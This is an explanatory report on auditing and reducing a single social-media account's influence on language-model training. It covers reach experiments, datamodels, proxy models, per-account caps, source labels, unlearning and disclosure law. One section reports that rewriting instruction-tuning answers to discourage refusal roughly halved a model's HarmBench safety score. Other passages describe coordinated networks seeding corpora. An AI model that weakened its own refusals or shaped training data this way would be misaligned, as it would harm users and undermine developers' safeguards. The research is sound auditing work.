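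Before training, the auditor should write down one main outcome, such as the share of answers to 200 fixed questions that assert A's claims. The auditor should also list the control claims and any secondary tests of memory and persona. With 20 independent outcomes and a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if A has no effect.

### Varying only reach

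The four corpora show the effect of A's text, but removing that text changes both volume and reach. The decisive comparison keeps A's posts and the total number of tokens fixed and changes only how far the posts spread.

An auditor can test the effect of reach by swapping the reach of two accounts, A and B, between two training corpora. Both corpora contain the same posts by both accounts. The first gives A's posts high engagement weights and includes copies and discussion of them, while B's posts appear once with no derived text. The second reverses these roles. The auditor trims the derived text so that both corpora have the same number of tokens. If the model asserts 30% of A's claims when A has high reach and 22% when B does, and B's claims show a similar gain when B has high reach, reach is the likely cause.

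Real accounts still differ in what people write about them, so a stricter experiment would use invented ones. A researcher could create 40 accounts with 100 posts each, choose 20 at random, and add copies and discussion only for those. Ordinary text would make up the rest of the corpus. Random choice would keep quotability from determining which accounts get high reach, and one training run would test all 40. However, nothing in the rest of the corpus would contradict the invented claims, so a model might learn them more easily than opinions about a real politician. No published experiment seems to have made either comparison for single accounts.

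### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They give the average percentage of answers that assert A's claims after five training runs on each corpus.

| Text connected with A | Flat weights | Engagement weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Own posts only | 23% | 32% |
| Derived text only | 28% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 36% |

With flat weights, A's own posts add 3 points on their own and the derived text adds 8. Together they add 10 points instead of 11. The difference is the interaction:

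interaction = both − own only − derived only + none

Under flat weights, the interaction is 30 − 23 − 28 + 20 = −1. Under engagement weights, the account's own posts add 12 points, derived text adds 10, and the interaction is 36 − 32 − 30 + 20 = −6. The total effect is therefore 16 points, compared with 10 under flat weights.

A negative interaction means the two kinds of text partly substitute for each other. If the developer removed only A's posts from the weighted corpus, the figure would fall by 6 of the 16 points, from 36% to 30%. A positive interaction would mean the discussion had more effect on a model that had also seen the posts.

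An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise from four corpora. If repeated runs on the same corpus have a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs per corpus give each interaction a margin of error of about 4 points. The auditor could detect the interaction of −6 but not the one of −1.

### Why one pair of models can mislead

A model's answers depend partly on the random seed, a number that sets its starting parameters and the order of its data. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing text changes that distribution, so an auditor who trains one model with A and one without it has a single draw from each of two distributions.

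In the worked example, removing only A's own posts from the flat corpus lowers the true average by 2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, comparing one model from each corpus would show a change in the wrong direction about 24% of the time. The auditor would need about 16 runs per corpus for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the same point about removing a single training example, a kind of test they call "not broken, just noisy". Earlier researchers had found the effect of such a removal hard to predict.

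Using the same seed doesn't remove all the noise. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of training with the same starting model, data and data order, and got different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across processors. Accuracy on their multiple-choice questions had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 4.9 points across three such runs. Deng and colleagues found hardware noise relatively small, but they compared it with the errors of attribution methods in smaller experiments.

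Nadkarni and colleagues' results also show why the auditor should retrain a model on the unchanged data for comparison. They chose questions that the models learned to answer correctly in the original run, but models retrained on the same data got only 78% to 90% of them right. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model scored 89.8% after retraining on unchanged data and 48.3% after they replaced the documents that a keyword search ranked most relevant. Comparing 48.3% with the original run's 100% would have overstated the effect by about 10 points.

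The average can also hide a real effect. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. An account could have a similar effect. Suppose half of the models trained with A assert its claims 50% of the time and the other half 10%, while every model trained without A asserts them 30% of the time. The averages are equal, but A has made the outcome much less predictable. The auditor should therefore publish the result of every run.

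Even a precise average doesn't show how A affected the one model that the developer released.

### Datamodels

If the auditor wants to compare many accounts, training separate sets of models for each one is wasteful. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, describe an alternative that uses the same models to test every training example. They trained image classifiers on many random subsets of a dataset, recorded each classifier's output for a given test image, and fitted a linear regression:

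ŷ = θ₀ + Σ θⱼxⱼ

Here ŷ is the predicted output, and xⱼ is 1 if the subset included training example j and 0 if it didn't. The coefficient θⱼ estimates how much that example changes the output. Most examples should have little effect on any one test image, so a penalty on large coefficients sets many of them to zero.

The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of newly trained classifiers. The method also predicted the effect of deliberately removing images. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images out of 50,000 was enough to cause a misclassification. But the method required training 300,000 classifiers on subsets containing half of CIFAR-10, and the whole project required about four million. That was possible because each CIFAR-10 classifier took about 17 seconds to train. *DsDm* (2024), which applies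 datamodels to choosing training data, describes direct regression as the optimal way to estimate the coefficients, but one that requires a lot of compute.

An auditor can reduce the computation needed by assigning coefficients to accounts instead of individual texts. For 50 accounts, with one coefficient for each account's own posts and another for the text derived from them, the regression has 100 coefficients plus a constant. If runs vary by 2 points, the auditor could estimate each coefficient to within about half a point by training 400 small models.

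A's coefficient would measure its average effect across corpora that each lack about half of the other accounts' text. If those accounts make the same claims as A, the coefficient would overstate the effect of removing only A. Adding the product of A's two variables to the regression would capture the interaction between A's posts and the derived text, and similar terms could cover accounts that often repeat each other.

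### Cheaper substitutes

#### Small proxy models

Developers often test a change to the data on a small proxy model before they train a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. A 57-million-parameter model usually responded to the choice of dataset in much the same way as one with 760 million parameters, although it used 175 times less computing power. A 40-million-parameter model, which used 370 times less, predicted the larger model's response poorly on two of the tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Both are question-answering tests, so they resemble an audit of A's claims more than most of the others do. The ten datasets also differed from one another far more than two corpora that differ only in A's text.

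A small model may fail to learn from A's text when a large one would. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the details, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Its recall improved quickly once the share exceeded about 30%. At a fixed share, recall jumped from near zero to above 60% once models passed a certain size. Gu and colleagues explain that a model uses its limited capacity where that reduces the loss most.

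A single account has far fewer facts to learn, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. Gu and colleagues also found that models learned more when the researchers kept only a random sample of the biographies, which made each one appear more often. A proxy is therefore more likely to miss A's rarely copied posts than A's most famous claims. A small assistant could also exaggerate A's effect, because instruction tuning removed more of the preference from the larger model in the experiment on companies such as Boeing and Airbus.

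The learning rate can also reverse a result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web corpus, one with stricter deduplication. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version gave better results. They explain this with the approximate change in test loss after one training step:

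change in loss ≈ −η g_v·g + ½η² gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g_v and g are the gradients of the test loss and the training loss, and H is the Hessian of the test loss. At a very low learning rate the first term determines which corpus is better, but at an ordinary rate the second can outweigh it. When Wang and colleagues trained the small model at a very low rate, its ranking of 23 corpora had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each corpus.

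That is good evidence for ranking corpora by overall loss, but weaker evidence for measuring one account's effect, because a model that changes very little at each step may not memorize A's posts or adopt A's claims. An auditor should repeat the test at several learning rates and at least three model sizes, and shouldn't treat a null result from the smallest model as evidence that A has no effect.

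#### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining takes much less compute than training from scratch, but it can only add A's text to a model that may already have learned from it. It works best when the original model saw almost none of that text, for example because A started posting after the model's training ended.

As in the Llama 2 experiment on scripted news, further training can overstate the effect of the new text because the model sees that text last. It can also understate A's effect if the model has already learned A's claims, because more copies would then change little. A null result then doesn't show that the earlier copies had no effect.

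#### Retraining from a late checkpoint

A developer could go back to a checkpoint 90% of the way through training and repeat only the last tenth without A. This keeps most of the original training, but the checkpoint was already trained on most of A's text. If the corpus contains one of A's posts and 40 exact copies in random order, the checkpoint was trained on about 37 of the 41, so the model's answers may barely change even if A dominates it.

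Nadkarni and colleagues avoided part of this problem by restarting training early, when their models were learning most of the tested facts. They still suspect that documents from before the restart helped the models retain some of the facts. They also changed only short stretches of training and caution that this limits what their results show about a finished model. A late restart is a better test if the developer saved most of A's text for the final stage. The auditor can check this from the order of the training data.

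## Reducing one account's weight

A developer who finds that account A dominates a model still has to decide how much weight to give A. The developer can't decide this by measurement alone, because some of A's reach may be a good reason to train on A's posts.

### Whether reach should count

Engagement is readily available evidence of quality. A post that thousands of people share is more likely to be clear or useful than a random one, and filtering with DataComp-LM's classifier, which was trained partly on upvoted Reddit posts, produced better models than uniform sampling did. Reach also indicates what people will ask about. If a head of government announces a policy in a post, users will want to know what it said, and a model trained on a single copy of the post among trillions of tokens may not have learned its contents. Uniform sampling ignores reach but favors volume, so it could give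 the Pravda network's millions of unread articles far more weight than a widely read columnist.

The case for limiting reach is that engagement reflects more than readers' judgment. A platform's ranking system determines which posts people see, and the platform's owner can change it, even to favor their own account. Coordinated accounts can like and repost each other. Many replies may mean that most readers think a post is wrong. If a model picks up A's phrases, its users will publish some of them, which could make A look even more popular in the next model's corpus.

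Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate reporting what A said from adopting A's views. A model should be able to report that A called the new bridge unsafe, but it shouldn't call the bridge unsafe just because many people shared A's post. Most arguments for counting reach concern reporting, while most arguments for limiting it concern adoption. A reasonable standard lets A's reach increase what the model can report about A, but not how often it asserts A's claims or imitates A's manner when nobody has mentioned A. If A is popular for being right, independent sources should support the same claims, and the model can learn them from those sources.

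This standard is hard to meet because pretraining has no separate controls for knowledge and adoption, so most of the available remedies reduce both.

### Selection, weighting and caps

An account gains weight in four ways: its posts are selected because they are popular, the developer repeats them, other people copy them, and other people discuss them. A developer can start by reducing the first two, removing likes, votes and similar signals from the selection rules. The main drawback is losing a simple spam filter. The results for starred code and PageRank suggest that models would lose little capability, though neither experiment involved social media posts. Some indirect selection for popularity would remain, because crawlers prioritize well-linked sites and quality classifiers may have learned from popular text. The change would not affect copying or discussion.

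Flatter weighting keeps engagement as a signal but reduces its effect. In the invented corpus, weighting by the square root of engagement lowers A's training weight from 5% to 0.3%. The same formula applies to every post, so the developer doesn't have to single anyone out. However, the model trains on a larger share of obscure posts, including more spam, and A's posts still get some extra repetition.

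A cap directly limits each account's total weight. Suppose the developer weights posts in proportion to engagement but allows no account more than 0.1% of the training weight, and only A would otherwise exceed that limit. The model then trains on each of A's posts about 10 times instead of 500. The table assumes that copies of A's posts and discussion of A draw as much engagement as the average post by anyone else.

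| Rule | A's own posts | Copies | Discussion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional weighting | 5.00% | 0.38% | 1.52% | 6.90% |
| Proportional weighting with a 0.1% cap | 0.10% | 0.40% | 1.60% | 2.10% |
| Same cap, with 3,000 of the 4,000 copies removed | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.60% | 1.80% |

The cap removes 98% of the weight of A's own posts but none of the weight of the discussion. The discussion's share rises slightly, because other text takes up the weight that A's posts lose. Deleting A's posts entirely would still leave copies and discussion with about 2% of the weight.

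A cap on A's own posts and unattributed copies is easier to defend than one that also covers discussion of A. If much of that discussion is critical, capping it would be a mistake, because the model would see fewer rebuttals of A and might become more likely to accept A's claims. The broader cap would also penalize journalists for covering a prominent person.

The cap should also apply within topics. If A writes mostly about one bridge, 0.1% of the whole corpus could still be most of the training text about that bridge. The developer also has to treat accounts under common control as one, or an operation like the Pravda network could avoid the cap by spreading its text over many sites.

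Capping web domains instead of accounts would be much more disruptive. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found that the most common 0.2% of web addresses in DataComp-LM's corpus supplied 41.6% of the text. These include large reference sites such as Wikipedia, so a strict cap would discard a lot of useful writing. It would also treat a social network with millions of users as a single author.

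### Copies and less-linked sources

Collapsing near copies reduces the weight A gains from reposts. This requires approximate matching, which takes more computation than exact matching and may remove harmless repetition, such as standard legal text. Quotations need more care, because cutting A's words out of an article that rebuts them leaves the rebuttal without the claim it answers. It would be better to keep quotations that name A and remove unattributed ones, because the named ones also teach the model who made the claim. Paraphrases and discussion of A's words would remain in the corpus.

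A developer can also take more text from sites that few others link to, as in the half-and-half mixture that Badoni and colleagues tested. This reduces the advantage of large platforms and the outlets that quote A most. Scoring the whole host graph takes little compute. Katz scores took under three hours on one high-end graphics processor, and betweenness scores took under six hours on four. But host scores can't separate A from other users of the same network, and a hobby blog can copy or argue about A as easily as a newspaper can.

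### Source labels

Labels could help separate knowledge from adoption, because they identify the speaker without removing any text. The best-known method is Gao and colleagues' MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain before its text. The model takes this label as input but doesn't learn to predict it. The last 10%, the cooldown, uses ordinary text so that the model also works without labels. When they skipped the cooldown, the model's average accuracy without labels was 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

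With the cooldown, a 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens, the same average an ordinary model reached after 240 billion. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found gains at four model sizes and with three corpora.

Their tests of different labels are more relevant to A. The model answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. It had evidently learned to associate sources with different kinds of text. Random codes worked as well as domain names on average, so a developer could label accounts without naming them. Full page addresses, which on a social network may include the account's handle, also worked about as well as domain names.

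None of this shows that a label keeps A's opinions out of answers to prompts without labels, which is what most users write, and Gao and colleagues didn't test that. The cooldown could also undo some of the benefit, because the model would see A's posts without labels at the end of training. A developer could leave A's posts out of that stage, but copies are harder to exclude because a post pasted into a forum is labeled with the forum's name.

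*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether labels help a model keep competing answers separate. The researchers trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, using two versions of the prompt that named different countries. They counted how often a model's preference between the two answers changed correctly with the country.

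| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The labels helped, but model size mattered much more, and even the better model failed on three quarters of the pairs. The test was also easier than the one A's case requires, because its prompts named the country, whereas a user who asks whether the bridge is safe won't say whose view they want.

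Labels might also help a model learn how far to trust A. In an experiment from *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and unlabeled descriptions agreed with one source more often than with the other. The fine-tuned model learned to give the more reliable source's answers. A source's record can also affect how much a model absorbs from its later statements, though *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) found only a small difference. Labeling A could backfire if thousands of followers repeat A's claims, because that agreement may teach the model to trust A more.

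The likely drawback of labels is worse performance on short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that training with web addresses improved results when the prompt contained five worked examples but not when it contained none. Gao and colleagues also used five examples in their main tests. Many people ask chatbots one-line questions, so a developer should test the model on such questions before adopting labels.

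Labels can also help with diagnosis. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model that learns to name the dataset behind an answer when the prompt starts with a special token. A developer could give A's posts and their copies their own tag and see which answers the model assigns to it. The model's tag would be a prediction, not a measurement of influence, so the developer should check a sample by retraining.

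### Repair after training

Changes to the corpus help only models trained afterwards. For a finished model, the repair that takes the fewest resources is more instruction tuning, for example on answers that attribute A's claims to A and describe the other evidence. In the experiment on popular tweets, however, extensive tuning only partly restored the model's abilities. Tuning may also leave A's influence in the underlying model, where an unusual prompt or later training could bring it out again.

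Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge or behavior from a finished model without retraining it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the suppressed behavior returned after training on independent facts, and another in which unlearning left gaps in neighboring knowledge. Even successful unlearning could remove the wrong thing in A's case, because a model that forgets A's claim about the bridge can't tell a user that A made it.

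#### Rewriting influential examples

A developer who has the instruction-tuning data can also change the examples behind a behavior and rerun the tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. They used influence functions to rank the tuning examples of four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, by their influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They took 2.5% of the examples from each end of the ranking and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the questions but rewrote the answers. They then retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

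Deleting or doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't produce a clearer pattern. Rewriting the answers so that they declined the question made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to give an answer made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, shows how large the differences are. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The model scored 0.841 without any changes. The selected examples are those that influence functions predicted would encourage refusal.

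| Change | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Rewriting random examples to discourage refusal produced about half the drop that rewriting selected ones did. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as far as the 0.334 reached by rewriting selected ones. Much of the effect therefore comes from the new answers, whichever examples they replace. Encouraging refusal also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

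These results suggest that deleting a few influential examples may change very little for account A. They don't show that a cap on A would fail, since Luo and colleagues studied instruction tuning and chose examples by influence instead of by author. Rewriting is promising where tuning examples state A's claims as fact. An answer that reads "The bridge is unsafe" could become "A has called the bridge unsafe", followed by what engineers found. Posts in a pretraining corpus are harder to rewrite, because changing the words under A's name would misquote A. The developer could instead replace unattributed copies with short reports of what A said, though nobody seems to have tested this. A's manner would be harder still to rewrite, because a sarcastic answer has no obvious correct version.

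#### Using attribution to choose future data

Matlin and colleagues argued in November 2026 that developers should judge attribution by whether it improves pretraining decisions. A text's influence on the last model doesn't necessarily mean developers should add or remove it for the next one, since a model may already have learned what the text teaches. Removing a text, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture also have different effects, so an estimate of one effect doesn't establish the others. They want developers to use attribution to find general properties of useful or harmful text, turn those into selection rules, and test the rules on new data.

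Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce toxic language in a small model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% but worsened perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by 21%. Whole documents were the wrong unit because their influence scores mixed toxic passages with common words and isolated oddities. When they instead penalized about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

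An audit of A might similarly show that unattributed quotations matter more than A's posts. The developer could then give less weight to unattributed copies of anyone's posts. Unlike a list of A's most influential posts, this rule would still work when another account becomes famous. Matlin and colleagues also insist on comparing such rules with less compute-intensive methods at the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution. That test is hard to pass because a per-account cap takes almost no compute.

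They report no new experiments, and they concede that their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat simpler selectors. Their standard also doesn't account for users and regulators who may want an audit to show whether A shaped a model that millions of people already use, even if the answer doesn't improve the next one.

### A check before release

Before changing anything, the developer should record A's training weight, both overall and for A's main topics, with separate figures for A's own posts, copies and discussion. The developer should also measure how often the model asserts A's claims compared with control claims, how accurately it reports what A said, how closely its manner resembles A's, and how well it does on general benchmarks. After the change, the developer should repeat these measurements on several retrained models and check whether another account has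 taken A's place.

The reweighting succeeds if the model asserts A's claims little more often than the controls but can still report what A said. The developer should set the limits in advance. For example, it might require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess to be below 5 percentage points, and allow the model's accuracy about what A said to fall by no more than 2 points. With 200 of A's claims and 200 controls, the margin of error could be about 5 points either way, so even an estimated excess of 1 point would fail. The developer would need more claims to show that a small remaining excess is acceptable. Lowering A's training weight doesn't guarantee success, because the model may have learned the same claims from other people.

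#### What the law requires

Current disclosure rules don't require a developer to publish any of this. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of content before any weighting. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A social network counts as one domain however many accounts it has. A developer that takes posts from its own social network need only give a general description of the service.

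The template doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources, and its section on removing illegal content explicitly excludes data selection practices. A provider could therefore weight posts by engagement and complete the template without mentioning it, though there are optional comment boxes where it could disclose more.

Compliance also looks poor. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, where the template calls for domain names. SpacexAI did much the same for Grok 4.5. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research project that grades the summaries, found 80 summaries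 and 46 models that seemed to lack one. It also cites a news report that the AI Office is investigating.

California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them. A developer might have to mention an engagement filter when describing those modifications, but the law doesn't require weights, thresholds or a ranking of sources. xAI is still trying to block the law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so the law remains in force.

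#### What a developer could publish

A useful disclosure would go beyond what both laws require without releasing the corpus. It would include the weighting formula and the list of top accounts that an auditor would ask for, and name any classifier trained on votes. The list should show the top accounts for each major topic as well as for the whole corpus, with separate figures for each account's own text and for copies of it. It should name public figures and organizations but use codes for private individuals, who didn't choose to have their text used for training.

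Outsiders also need a way to check the list. Under a confidentiality agreement, an independent auditor could draw a million texts at random from the training stream, counting each repeat, and recalculate the weights. If an account had 0.1% of the weight and texts were of equal length, about 1,000 of its posts would appear in the sample, which is enough to estimate its weight to within about 6% of the true figure. The auditor could also run the tests of A's claims on the released model, and should keep some of the questions secret so the developer can't train the model to pass them.
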